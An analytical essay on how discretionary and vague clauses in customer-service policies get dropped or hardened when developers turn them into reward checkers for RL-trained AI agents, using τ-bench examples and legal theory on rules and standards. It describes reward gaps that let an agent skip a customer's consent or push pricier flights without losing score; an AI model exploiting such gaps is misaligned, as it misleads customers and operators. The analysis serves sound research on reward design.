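# Discretionary and open-textured clauses in customer-service policies, and what agents learn when a reward checker drops or hardens them

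## How a written policy becomes a reward, and which clauses resist it

A customer-service policy sets out what a company's staff must, may and must not do for customers, including who gets a refund, which bookings can change, and when to pass a case to a supervisor. Companies write these policies for people, and many clauses require the reader's judgment. For example, staff "may offer a gesture" to an annoyed customer, a shop takes back goods in "unused condition", and a manager can waive a fee in "extenuating circumstances". Companies now give similar policies to AI agents, which are language models that talk with customers and use software to issue refunds or change bookings. Developers train some of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent handles many cases, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

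The agent's score often comes from a program, here called the reward checker, which a developer writes from the company's written policy. A 30-day refund limit takes one line of code. "May offer a gesture" has no obvious equivalent in code, so the developer either leaves it out or replaces it with a firmer rule. The agent then trains against a policy that differs from the one the company wrote.

### Training a service agent in simulation

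Much of the work on such agents builds on the set-up in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The agent is a language model whose standing instructions contain the written policy. It can make tool calls, which are software actions that read or change a company database. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent never sees. At each turn the agent either sends a message or makes a tool call. When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program computes the reward.

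In an example from Yao and colleagues, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The agent looks up the booking and finds a basic economy ticket, which cannot be changed under the policy. The customer bought it less than 24 hours ago, though, so the agent offers to cancel it and book a new one. The customer settles for the cancellation. The agent had to combine a database record, two policy clauses and the customer's wishes, but the only lasting trace is one changed field in the database.

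Reinforcement learning repeats such conversations many times. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the agent attempts the same task several times, and training shifts it towards the attempts that score above the group's average. Training can also use past conversations with real customers instead of simulated ones. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a support agent trained with GRPO on 4,270 such conversations, with the human operators' replies as the reference. Other developers simulate the company as well as the customer. The pipeline in *AgentSkiller* (2026) turns policy documents into working servers and is meant to produce code that implements the policy faithfully, which assumes that the policy can be implemented in code.

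An agent can also lose reward for reasons unrelated to the policy, because the simulated customer makes mistakes. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, annotators read conversations and found errors by the simulated customer in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail and 16% of telecom. The errors were bad enough to make the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively.

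### How the grading works

τ-bench grades by outcome. For each task the annotators write down an answer key, the single set of database changes that counts as correct, plus any facts the customer must hear. The reward is a product, r = r_action × r_output. The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the annotated one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required strings. Anything else scores 0. In one retail task the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, will take whichever saves more money if only one is possible, and wants to know both amounts. The key holds one tool call, the return of the bottle to a particular credit card, and two strings, "54.04" and "41.64". How the agent gets there does not matter.

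This works only if each task has exactly one right ending, and Yao and colleagues worked hard to make that true. They wrote a script for the customer, ran an agent on it, read the conversation, removed whatever had left room for two outcomes, and repeated the process. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked those with low success. This work removed ambiguities from the customer's script, such as a missing payment method that would let the customer pick a different card in each run. But a clause that begins "the agent can offer" allows at least two final databases, one with the offer and one without, and adding detail about the customer does not rule out either.

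Barres and colleagues added more kinds of checks in τ²-bench. A task can use the database comparison, the check on communicated facts, assertions about the final state of the world ("the phone has service"), plain-language assertions about the conversation, or a check that particular tool calls took place. The telecom tasks use only assertions about the final state. Airline and retail still use the two older checks, on the database and on communicated facts, and *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) defines success there by a database rate and a communication rate. According to UK Government BEIS documentation, a newer banking domain replaces the single policy file with a knowledge base that the agent has to search. Its reward, as *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes it, is still based on the correct end state of the records (or the correct action) together with every required fact.

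A reward checker can also test the clauses themselves. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) starts with a program, compiled from a written policy, that denies any tool call that breaks a rule. The reward for a conversation is r = u − λv, where u is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise, v is the number of calls the program would deny, and λ sets how much each violation lowers the reward. Yu uses u and v to sort good conversations from bad ones and trains on the sorted pairs, rather than optimising r directly. Such programs are built from yes-or-no questions about recorded facts. For example, *Think Before You Act* (2026), which also compiles policies into checks, includes a check for whether tool results show that the customer made the booking within the last 24 hours.

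Trainers have good reasons to like both designs. Yao and colleagues call theirs "fast to compute and faithful" and present it as a replacement for subjective, noisy human judgments. Yu notes that the checker is deterministic, needs no human labels, and gives the rule behind every denial, so a developer can trace a strange score to its source. Speed is another reason. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared its compiled checks with a language model that reads the dialogue before each database change. The language model added 74% to the average running time of a simulation and needed 347 extra calls over 250 airline conversations, while the compiled checks took microseconds and needed no extra calls. The added time and calls would multiply over a training run.

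The same papers describe the limits of this kind of reward. Yu writes that it is "exact with respect to its predicates, not to the author's intent". Yao and colleagues note that r = 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a good conversation, since an agent can process a return without first getting the customer's explicit yes and still reach the right database state. The policy requires that yes, but the reward doesn't check for it. This clause is precise, so vagueness is not the only reason clauses are left out of the reward, though it is the hardest to fix.

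### Four kinds of clause that resist encoding

A *discretion clause* permits an action without requiring it. In the case that led to the Canadian Transportation Agency's *Decision No. 85-C-A-2017* (2017), Air Canada argued that its offer of 15% off a future ticket was a "good will gesture", and that it therefore did not owe the passengers 15% of the fares they had already paid. The argument depends on the offer being optional, meaning that an airline complies with its policy whether or not it makes the offer.

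An *evaluative term*, such as "unused", requires somebody to judge a quality. A jacket with its tags on is unused and one worn for a month is not, but the word doesn't settle the case of a jacket worn for ten minutes at home to check the fit. Philosophers of law call such a word open-textured, meaning that it is clear in ordinary cases but leaves unforeseen ones undecided. The τ²-bench retail policy avoids the problem by leaving out the condition of the goods. It allows returns of orders whose status in the database is "delivered". Yao and colleagues tried to design the simplest policies they could, so their benchmark probably contains fewer evaluative terms than a real shop's policy. A few remain, such as the ban on "subjective recommendations" in all three τ²-bench domains.

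An *open-ended exception* lifts a rule on grounds that nobody has listed in full. Etihad's guidance on cancelled flights gives exact numbers, including notice periods of 14 and 7 days and a delay of 8 hours that counts as a cancellation. It also has a clause about "extraordinary circumstances beyond the airline's control", with strikes and the Sabbath as examples. A program can search a record for the word "strike", but it cannot list the circumstances that the drafters left to be decided later.

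A *vague threshold* limits the amount or degree of something without setting an exact cut-off. For example, the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires an airline with an oversold flight to bump only the "smallest practicable number" of passengers against their will. Similarly, a shop might require customers to report damage "shortly after delivery". Some delays would clearly be too long, but there is no exact day on which a report becomes late.

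In three of these, the program can't tell whether a condition is met because it lacks either a fact or a cutoff for judging the facts. Better records would help with some of these cases. For example, a photograph of the jacket would settle many disputes over "unused". Discretion is different because both actions remain open even when all the facts are known. Lawyers would call most of these clauses standards, whose content is settled only when someone applies them, as opposed to rules such as "30 days", whose content is fixed in advance.

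Somebody could resolve a gap or contradiction in a policy by supplying the answer in a sentence, but the author of a discretion clause considered the matter and decided to leave it to whoever handles the case. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) describes a gap in the τ² airline policy, which forbids modifying basic economy flights but leaves unclear whether an agent may cancel the booking and make a new one to the same effect. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) includes both gaps and contradictions. A developer has to reconstruct a retailer's policy from documents that omit some points and disagree on others, while a simulated client knows the missing points and which version is current.

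### The $50 certificate

The airline policy in τ²-bench contains a clause that illustrates all of this, and the rest of the discussion will return to it. When a customer complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel their booking, the agent "can offer a certificate as a gesture" after confirming the facts and making the change or cancellation. The certificate is worth $50 per passenger. (A similar clause for cancelled flights gives $100 per passenger and doesn't require a change.) To qualify, the customer must have silver or gold membership, travel insurance, or a business-class seat. The agent must not bring up compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and the section ends by banning compensation for any other reason.

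The 2024 version from Yao and colleagues put the membership, insurance and cabin conditions inside the clause. Barres and colleagues moved those conditions into a separate sentence and added the closing ban, but kept the word "can".

| What the clause turns on | Where a program could find it |
|---|---|
| Silver or gold membership | Customer's profile |
| Travel insurance, business cabin, number of passengers | Reservation record |
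| Delay | Flight status for that date |
| Change or cancellation of the reservation | Reservation record and log of tool calls |
| Certificate and its amount | Tool call that issues it |
| Agent's check of the facts | Partly in the log, as look-ups |
| Complaint, request for compensation, wish to change or cancel | Only in the words of the conversation |
| Whether to make the gesture | Nowhere |

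Noah Muller, the customer in one of the tasks that Cao examines, has gold membership, travel insurance, and a basic economy reservation for one passenger, with one of its four flights delayed. A program can determine from his record that he meets the eligibility condition in two ways and that the right amount would be $50. It can also flag a $200 certificate, or a certificate for a regular member in economy with no insurance. Whether he asked for compensation is harder to check because it requires interpreting free text, though a language model could probably do it well enough. For the last row of the table, the program has no data to check.

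The clause is also ambiguous, which is separate from the discretion it gives the agent. Cao describes two readings of "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling". On the strict reading, the agent must complete a change or cancellation before offering a certificate. On the lenient reading, the phrase only describes the usual order of events, so a customer who keeps the reservation can still get one. Cao drafts an additional sentence that would establish the strict reading, but the agent could still choose whether to offer a certificate to a customer who meets every condition.

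### Dropped and hardened clauses

A *dropped clause* appears in the written policy but has no counterpart in the reward checker, like τ-bench's requirement that the agent get an explicit yes from the customer. A *hardened clause* is one that the checker replaces with a fixed condition, a duty or a ban. For example, "shortly after delivery" becomes "within seven days of delivery", and "can offer a certificate" becomes "must offer", "must not offer" or a formula such as "offer if the customer is a gold member and the delay exceeds three hours".

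A discretionary clause can harden without a compiler, and without anyone deciding to harden it. The τ²-bench answer key for Noah Muller contained a $50 certificate, rightly or wrongly. Because the final database has to match the key exactly, an agent that read "can" as permission and made no offer would score 0. A key that accepts only one outcome cannot leave the choice to the agent, so the permission became a duty for this customer. It would have become a ban if the annotator had left the certificate out.

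When a reward checker drops a clause, the effect depends on whether the clause is an exception to a rule or a standard that stands alone. Dropping an exception makes the checker penalize permitted conduct. Suppose a policy allows no refunds after 30 days except in extenuating circumstances. Without the exception, every refund after day 30 counts as a violation, so an agent that refunds a customer who spent the month in hospital loses reward for doing what the company allows. Dropping a standalone standard, such as the ban on subjective recommendations, leaves forbidden conduct unpenalized because there is no base rule left to check. An agent that talks up the more expensive flight then scores the same as one that doesn't, as long as the final bookings match.

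When a checker omits a discretion clause, it can end up either allowing everything the clause governed or forbidding it. The certificate clause is an exception to the ban that closes its section, so a checker that keeps the ban but drops the clause will count every delay certificate as a violation. If the developer leaves out the whole compensation section, the result depends on how the checker treats actions it doesn't mention. In a rule-based program like Yu's, a call that no rule covers passes, so the agent could send any amount to anybody without adding to v. If the checker instead compares the database with a goal state, a certificate that the key does not list makes the two differ, and the agent scores 0.

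## What legal theory says about rules, standards and discretion

A legislature hardens a standard when it writes "30 days" instead of "a reasonable time", and a police force that stops enforcing a statute in effect drops it. Legal theorists have argued over these choices for decades, mostly with judges and drivers in mind. Their work helps explain why careful drafting can fix some clauses in a service policy but not others, and what drawbacks each fix has.

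### Open texture

The idea of open texture comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. His 1945 paper *Verifiability* attacked the doctrine that a sentence has meaning only if observation can conclusively verify it. Someone can check the claim that there is a cat next door by looking at the animal, stroking it and hearing it purr. Waismann asked what they should say if the creature later grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. Nobody has needed a definition of "cat" that covers these events, and one that covered them would miss others. Margalit, in *Open Texture*, summarises Waismann's conclusion that rules cannot settle how an empirical term applies in every possible situation, because nobody can envisage every situation.

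*Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) takes open texture to mean that, however tightly people define an expression, there are still possible cases, perhaps remote ones, in which there is no right answer to whether it applies. Waismann's German word for this was *Porosität*, or porosity.

Open texture differs from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because even people who know the word well disagree about particular shades. "Gold" is clear in ordinary use, but it might become unclear if somebody found a metal that passed every test for gold and also gave off an unknown radiation. Waismann described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness. *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle* stresses that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. A shop can end its disputes over "shortly after delivery" by writing "within seven days".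 It can also define "unused" as "worn indoors for less than five minutes, tags attached", which settles the case of a jacket that a customer tried on at home, but not of one that nobody wore and that hung for a month in a smoker's hallway. The shop could add a sentence about smoke, but other cases it had not foreseen could still arise.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann blurs a point about meaning with one about knowledge. The distinction matters when a shop has to decide whether a returned jacket is "unused". If nobody knows whether the customer wore it, the shop lacks evidence, which a photograph might supply. But the shop could know the jacket's whole history and still be unable to say whether a smoky jacket counts as "unused", and a photograph wouldn't help because the uncertainty is about what the word means.

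Storing an order's status in a database moves the open texture of "delivered" from the program to the person who sets the status. The status takes one of a few values, so a program that checks whether it is "delivered" always gets an answer. In that respect it resembles a triangle, which Waismann contrasted with empirical terms because a description of its three sides is complete. But when a courier leaves a parcel with a neighbour who then goes on holiday, the courier still has to decide what to enter in the app.

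### Core and penumbra

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the Oxford legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. A judge can't deduce a verdict on roller skates from the rule alone, because somebody first has to decide whether they count as vehicles.

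Three years later, in *The Concept of Law*, Hart adopted Waismann's term and gave two reasons why drafters cannot avoid a penumbra. They don't know all the facts that the future will bring, and for that reason they also haven't fully decided what they want. People who ban vehicles to keep a park quiet have not decided how much quiet they would give up for a child with an electric toy car, because the question hasn't come up. When it does, they have to weigh quiet against the child's play, and their aim becomes more exact.

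Hart's point about aims is the more awkward one for a developer who is turning a policy into code, because the company may not have decided what an unclear clause means. The simulated client in *τ^τ-Bench* has the answers, but a real retailer may have no view about smoky hallways until somebody returns the jacket. If the developer asks before then, the retailer can form a view on the spot, but it is making new policy without an actual case to consider. Hart thought that legal systems have to balance two needs. People need rules that they can apply to themselves without asking an official, and officials need to leave some questions open until a concrete case shows what is at stake.

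Lon Fuller thought Hart had made even the easy cases look too easy. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked how Hart would apply his rule against vehicles in the park if local patriots mounted a working Second World War truck there on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition. Fuller's other example is a rule that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who was waiting upright for a delayed train at three in the morning when an officer heard him gently snoring. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. The rule's wording covers the passenger but not the man with the pillow, and most people would want the opposite result. On Fuller's account, readers find a rule easy when its wording and purpose lead to the same result, so they don't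 notice that they consulted the purpose.

Hart had part of an answer in his 1958 article, where he warned against treating every legal question as if it lay in the penumbra. A rule with no clear cases could not guide anyone. In the introduction to his *Essays in Jurisprudence and Philosophy* (1983), he conceded that a rule's obvious or agreed purpose can settle a case that its words leave open, and can even give a word a different meaning within the rule than it has elsewhere. He kept the distinction between core and penumbra but no longer based it on language alone.

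The disagreement matters for reward checkers because a program compares recorded facts with conditions and has no access to a purpose unless somebody encodes it. If Hart's original picture is right, a program will do well in the core and go wrong at the edges, where a careful developer might expect trouble, but if Fuller is right, it will also go wrong where the words look clear. Suppose a shop's policy sends every refund to the original payment card so that nobody can divert the money, and a customer's bank has cancelled the card after a fraud. "Original payment card" has almost no penumbra here, and a checker would reward the agent for sending the money to the cancelled card. The memorial truck may be a contrived example, but the snoring passenger is realistic, since more people doze off in railway stations than bring pillows to sleep there. Human courts handle such cases using canons of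 interpretation, which are conventions for reading legal texts. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting these canons for AI systems.

### Why rules miss their purpose in both directions

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer describes a rule as attaching a consequence to a factual condition, with a justification behind that condition. For example, a restaurant owner whose diners have complained about a troublesome dog puts up a sign that says "No dogs allowed". The justification is to keep diners from being annoyed, and the owner picked dogs because they often annoy diners. The sign is over-inclusive because it also keeps out a dog that would have slept under the table, and under-inclusive because it lets in other nuisances, such as a shouting guest. A more detailed sign would reduce both faults,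 but removing them altogether would take a standard, such as "Nothing annoying allowed".

Schauer also held that a rule must still bind when it gives the wrong answer. A waiter who inspects each dog and admits the harmless ones is applying the rule's justification and treating the sign as a hint. So Schauer could agree with Fuller that keeping the memorial truck out of the park is a bad result, and still say that the rule clearly covers the truck. Open texture, where the words don't settle whether the rule applies, is a separate problem, and a drafter who fixes one problem may not fix the other.

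Schauer's reasons for accepting a rule's mistakes include predictability and saved effort, but the most relevant to service policies is distrust. If staff give certificates to their friends, a manager may lose more by letting them use judgment than by imposing a crude rule. The same goes for an AI agent that gives in to whichever customer argues longest. Bernstein (2025), in *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules*, makes the related complaint that the US Supreme Court's standards for lower courts give judges so much discretion that the outcomes are often inconsistent and unworkable. These are good reasons for a company to write a rule, but weaker reasons for a developer to harden a clause that the company chose to leave open, since the developer can't know how far the company distrusts its agent.

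The earlier airline certificate formula, "offer if the customer is a gold member and the delay exceeds three hours", has both of Schauer's faults, over-inclusiveness and under-inclusiveness. A gold member who slept through a four-hour delay in the lounge would get a certificate, while an insured traveller who missed a funeral because of a two-hour delay would not. Adding conditions would help in both cases. However, calling either result wrong assumes that the certificate clause has a purpose to judge it by, and it is not obvious that a clause with "can" in it has one.

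### Weak and strong discretion

Ronald Dworkin supplied the vocabulary for this problem in his 1967 article *The Model of Rules*. He compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, because discretion exists only as an area that surrounding restrictions leave open. He then distinguished several meanings of the word.

Dworkin distinguished a weak sense of discretion from a strong one. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has discretion in the weak sense. He has to use judgment, because experience is hard to compare, but the lieutenant who gave the order can still tell him he chose the wrong men. If the lieutenant says "take any five men", the sergeant has discretion in the strong sense, because he can choose any five without disobeying. Dworkin added that the lieutenant can still criticise the choice as stupid, malicious or careless.

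"Use judgment to decide whether the circumstances are extenuating" gives an agent weak discretion. A month in hospital is a better ground than a forgotten calendar entry, and a supervisor who read the whole file could tell the agent that it had decided wrongly under the policy. "May offer a certificate" looks like strong discretion, because once the customer meets the conditions, both an offer and a refusal comply. A bare "use judgment" could mean either. A workable test is whether a supervisor who knew all the facts could say that the agent had broken the policy, rather than merely been mean or wasteful.

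The two kinds of discretion cause different problems for a reward checker. With weak discretion, there is a better answer that the program can't find, but a more capable judge, whether a person or a model, would come closer. With strong discretion, there is no single right answer. The checker can test the limits on that discretion, here the recorded conditions for the $50 certificate, but within those limits it has to give an offer and a refusal the same score for compliance. A more capable judge that insisted on one right outcome would repeat the program's mistake.

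Dworkin would have resisted so sharp a line. Hart claimed that judges have discretion in the penumbra, and Dworkin argued that legal principles bind them even where no rule settles the case. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889, a young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Company policies contain principles too. If an airline tells its staff to treat like customers alike, an agent that offers a certificate to one gold member and refuses it to another in the same position has arguably broken the policy, and the discretion given by "may" is then closer to weak discretion. Hart replied, in a postscript published in 1994 after his death, that principles limit choice but don't always eliminate it. That seems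 right for the certificate. The clause describes it as a gesture and gives no further purpose, so any principle would have to come from elsewhere in the policy.

Dworkin also noted another weak sense of discretion, in which nobody can reverse an official's decision. Hart had already shown in *The Concept of Law* why a final decision need not be a correct one. A scorer's ruling in a game may be final, but players can still say that the scorer applied the scoring rule badly. Hart contrasted this with an imaginary game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses. A benchmark's answer key is final in the same way as a scorer's ruling. The $50 certificate in Noah Muller's key may or may not be right under the airline's policy, and the score stands either way. Human players can judge a ruling against the rule, but reinforcement learning adjusts an agent by the rulings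 alone. The agent is therefore rewarded as if it were playing scorer's discretion, for matching the key whether or not the key follows the policy.

### What a rule costs

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats whether a rule is worth having as an economic question. He distinguishes rules from standards only by when their content is decided, as the definitions introduced earlier do. A rule usually costs more to create, because someone has to investigate and decide in advance. A standard usually costs more to use, because people who want to comply and the adjudicator who later judges their conduct all have to work out what it requires. Since the cost of creating a rule comes only once and the cost of using a standard recurs with each case, the choice depends heavily on how often the question arises.

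Some invented figures make this concrete. Suppose that a retailer could replace "unused condition" with a detailed definition. Studying past returns, writing the definition and testing the code would cost $2,000, against $100 for drafting the standard. Applying the definition costs $0.10 a case and applying the standard costs $5, mostly for a reviewer's time. For n cases the totals are:

- rule: 2,000 + 0.10n
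- standard: 100 + 5n

The two costs are equal when n = (2,000 − 100) / (5 − 0.10), which is about 387.8. At 387 returns the standard is still cheaper, by $3.70. From 388 returns the rule is cheaper, and the saving grows by $4.90 with each further return.

A training run reaches such numbers quickly. If an agent attempted each of the 4,270 conversations in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* eight times, and one in twenty involved the clause, the checker would apply it about 1,700 times in a single pass. A developer considering cost alone would therefore have good reason to write rules.

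Frequency favors a rule only when the cases are similar. Five hundred jacket returns may all raise the same question about tags and wear, but the same number of appeals to "extenuating circumstances" may involve illness, bereavement, floods, a jailed spouse and several hundred other grounds. A rule about jailed spouses would settle perhaps one of those appeals. A clause with many rare grounds can therefore be a poor candidate for a rule even if it comes up every day.

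Kaplow also separates a law's form from its level of detail, since both rules and standards can be simple or complicated. Critics who call rules over- and under-inclusive often compare a simple rule with a standard applied by an ideal judge who weighs everything. A definition of "unused" with separate conditions for shoes, swimwear and electronics could fit its purpose better than a one-word standard applied by a clerk with forty parcels to clear. But a more detailed definition takes more work to write, and someone has to decide how much detail is enough.

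Another part of the analysis applies less well to training. People can often find out what a rule requires more easily than they can predict how an adjudicator will apply a standard, so their conduct is more likely to match a rule. A customer who reads "30 days" knows the deadline. An agent in training can read the written policy but normally can't read the checker, so it has to learn the checker's version of the clause from individual scores, even when the developer has written that version as an exact rule.

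### Adding the cost of wrong decisions

The figures so far are for a rule and a standard that produce equally good decisions. Now suppose that each wrong decision, meaning one that the retailer would reject after looking at the case properly, costs the retailer $100 in lost goodwill or goods. The expected loss per case is the error rate times $100, which is added to the cost of applying the clause.

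| Error rates | Rule, cost per case | Standard, cost per case | Where the rule becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $0.10 | $5.00 | From 388 cases |
| Rule 5%, standard 2% | $5.10 | $7.00 | Above 1,000 cases |
| Rule 8%, standard 2% | $8.10 | $7.00 | Never |
| Rule 5%, standard 10% | $5.10 | $15.00 | From 192 cases |

The rule that errs in 8% of cases costs more than the standard to write and more per case, so a higher volume of returns only increases the loss. With these figures, higher volume favours a rule only if its error rate is less than 4.9 percentage points above the standard's, because a gap of that size cancels the rule's whole $4.90 advantage. The bottom row illustrates the argument from distrust. When the people who apply the standard make more mistakes than the rule does, the rule recovers its extra writing cost in half the time.

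There are two reasons to be cautious about the table. First, it treats all mistakes alike, but a rule repeats the same mistake whenever the same case returns, while a tired reviewer errs in both directions. A consistent mistake is probably more damaging to a system that learns from its scores. Second, the error rates assume that the retailer, on reflection, has a preferred answer. It usually does for "unused", but it may not have one for an individual case under "may offer a gesture", and then the error rate is meaningless. A developer who reports that a hardened discretion clause is "95% accurate" must first have decided what the agent should have chosen.

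### Hardened and unenforced standards in the courts

Courts harden standards too. The Florida Supreme Court created a checklist for deciding when a drug dog's alert gives the police probable cause for a search. The checklist included records of the dog's performance in the field. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected the checklist and told judges to look at all the circumstances.

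*Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) studies instructions in which a higher court forbids lower courts to turn its standard into rules. It argues that such bans reduce problems of fit and give trial judges more independence. They also discourage experiments, make decisions less transparent and produce uniformity that is only apparent, presumably because judges can recite the same test and still decide differently. Coenen opposes the bans, with qualifications. Lower courts learn from applying a standard repeatedly, and a higher court that won't let them turn what they learn into rules loses the chance to refine its own law.

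This is the best argument for hardening, and it also applies to companies. A retailer that has judged ten thousand returns probably knows more about what "unused" means than it has written into its policy. But a lower court publishes its reasons and a higher court can reverse it, whereas a hardened clause in a reward checker may sit in code that nobody at the company has read. Coenen's reasoning supports hardening when the company can see the new rule and remove it.

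Some laws stay on the books without being enforced, like policy clauses that a reward checker drops. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, model what people learn from non-enforcement. When a state doesn't enforce a rule, people get a fairly clear signal that it lacks the capacity to do so, and they can break the rule to some extent without being punished. Non-enforcement of a standard is harder to interpret. A driver who isn't stopped for driving "unreasonably fast" can't tell whether the police were absent or thought the speed reasonable, and this uncertainty may keep the driver compliant.

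A dropped standard can still influence people who suspect that it might be enforced. This mechanism does not apply to AI agents trained with GRPO, which works only from scores. If the checker has dropped a clause, breaking it never lowers a score. An agent might still follow the clause because of its earlier training or because its instructions contain the written policy, but the reward would do nothing to maintain that behavior.

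### Microdirectives

In all the arguments so far, lawmakers have to choose between deciding early and deciding well. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that technology will remove this choice. Lawmakers would enact a goal, and machines would translate it into a catalogue of simple commands for every possible scenario, then send people the command that fits when they need to act. Such a command, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive, would be as clear as a rule and as closely fitted to the case as a standard. For example, a driver's dashboard might show the speed the law requires on that road in the current rain.

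An airline could try the same with its certificates. It would state what they are meant to achieve, a model would estimate their effect on each customer, and the agent would receive an instruction such as "offer this passenger $50". A reward checker could then verify the offer by simply comparing it with the instruction.

The difficulty is stating what the gesture is for. A system that minimises compensation will never recommend a certificate, and one that maximises customer satisfaction will recommend one to everybody. The airline has to decide how much money to give up for goodwill, and it may have written "can" to avoid that decision. It could instead use the machine to predict what experienced staff would do, which needs no stated goal. But this requires many past decisions and copies any favouritism in them. The machine also stops learning once it has replaced the staff, because nobody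 is left to make new decisions. Nor is a prediction quite a use of discretion, since the clause still permits either choice even if the model shows that staff offered a certificate to 60% of similar passengers.

Waismann's argument also applies to the catalogue, because no list of commands can cover every scenario if nobody can envisage them all. A predictive model doesn't work from a list, so it will produce an output for the smoky jacket as readily as for the one with its tags on. This is useful in practice because the agent always has an output to act on, but it doesn't show that there was a right answer to predict.

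Other critics worry about what would be lost along with the uncertainty. Weber (2020), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, examines a related forecast of a legal system in which software answers every question with certainty. Weber grants that such a system would be efficient and help people plan. But he distinguishes a weak form of predictability, which only tells people what will happen to them, from a strong form that restrains arbitrary power because officials must give reasons that people can understand and contest. A black box can provide the weak form without the strong one. Lucy, in *The Death of Law*, defends the law's practice of ignoring most of what makes people different, a kind of equality that commands fitted to each individual would end. For example, a driver who causes a crash can't escape liability in negligence by pleading a divorce, the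 flu and a bad night's sleep, because the same standard of competence applies to everybody.

These objections have less force in customer service, because an airline doesn't have the power of a state and its passengers can fly with another carrier. They still have some force, because a passenger who gets no certificate when her neighbour gets one will ask why, and the model's choice alone is a poor explanation.

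Some writers doubt the forecast. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* argues that code is an attempt to eliminate the ambiguity and flexibility of legal language, and that most efforts to rewrite legal rules as code will fail, as attempts to replace all standards with rules have failed. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* accepts that computation will change the law, but expects it to favour standards, because better search and prediction reduce uncertainty about how a standard will apply, which is its main drawback. Kaplow's arithmetic gives a similar result if machines make judgment cheaper. If the cost of applying the retailer's standard falls from $5 to $0.50 and errors are left out, the rule needs 4,750 cases to break even instead of 388. For training, a shift towards standards looks more plausible, because language models have made rough judgment cheap without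 making anyone's goals more precise.

Casey has since argued, in a talk titled *The Short Happy Life of Rules and Standards*, that the distinction between rules and standards has no coherent unifying principle and may be near the end of its useful life. That may be true of law in general, but Kaplow's timing test is still usable for a reward checker. It separates clauses whose content the developer fixed when writing the code from clauses whose content the checker settles when it scores the conversation.

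### Which clauses can become rules

Vague thresholds should be the easiest to harden. The author of "shortly after delivery" wanted a limit but didn't pick one, and seven days will usually serve as well as six or eight. A fixed limit is somewhat unfair to the customer who reports the damage on day eight, and it requires further small decisions. Programmers encoding a speed limit, for example, must decide how long a car has to exceed it before they count a violation. Some thresholds are harder to replace with a number. The "smallest practicable number" of bumped passengers depends on the flight, the volunteers and the weather, so any fixed number would defeat the clause.

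A company can write rules for the core cases of an evaluative term such as "unused", where cases are common and alike. Each further condition covers a smaller group of cases but takes about as much work to draft, so eventually another isn't worth writing. Because such terms are open-textured, some cases will always be left over. A company can reasonably accept this if mistakes in those cases do little harm, and it can use Kaplow's method to check.

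Open-ended exceptions fare worse, because they exist to cover grounds that nobody thought of. A list of accepted grounds is useful, and a company can extend it as new cases come in. But once a developer closes the list, the clause becomes a different exception that covers only foreseen misfortunes, and a customer with an unforeseen one is back under the general rule. More careful drafting can't fix this, because drafters can't list grounds they haven't foreseen.

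A discretion clause loses its function more directly. If "may offer" becomes "must offer", customers who learn of the offer can demand it as an entitlement. If it becomes "must not offer", the agent can't make the offer at all. A formula with ten conditions also removes the agent's discretion, because it decides every case in advance. Extra detail improves a definition of "unused" because there is something for the definition to approximate. Strong discretion has no such target, so a more detailed formula only settles more of the agent's choices in advance.

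Some companies, however, write "may" only to avoid a legal obligation, and expect staff to pay every time the conditions hold. Hardening such a clause into a duty changes little in the agent's daily work, though it may change the company's legal position. The developer can't tell from the wording whether a "may" is of this kind or grants real discretion, so they have to ask the company, which may not have considered the question before.

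These predictions can be tested by having programmers separately encode the same legal text. If Hart is right, their programs should agree on ordinary cases and differ on borderline ones. If Fuller is right, the programs should also differ depending on what the programmers were told about the text's purpose, even where its wording looks exact.

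## Experiments in which people turned legal text into code

A speed limit seems easy to encode because both the limit and the car's speed are numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti used one to test how much programmers would differ when encoding the same rule. Hartzog and Conti presented the paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, at a Stanford conference in April 2013 (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013).

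### One speed limit, 52 programs

The researchers used a sensor to record a car's speed over an hour-long commute, then gave the data to 52 programmers. Each independently wrote a program that checked the speeds against the limit and issued mock tickets. Some had instructions to follow the letter of the law and some its intent, while others worked from a detailed specification. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog.

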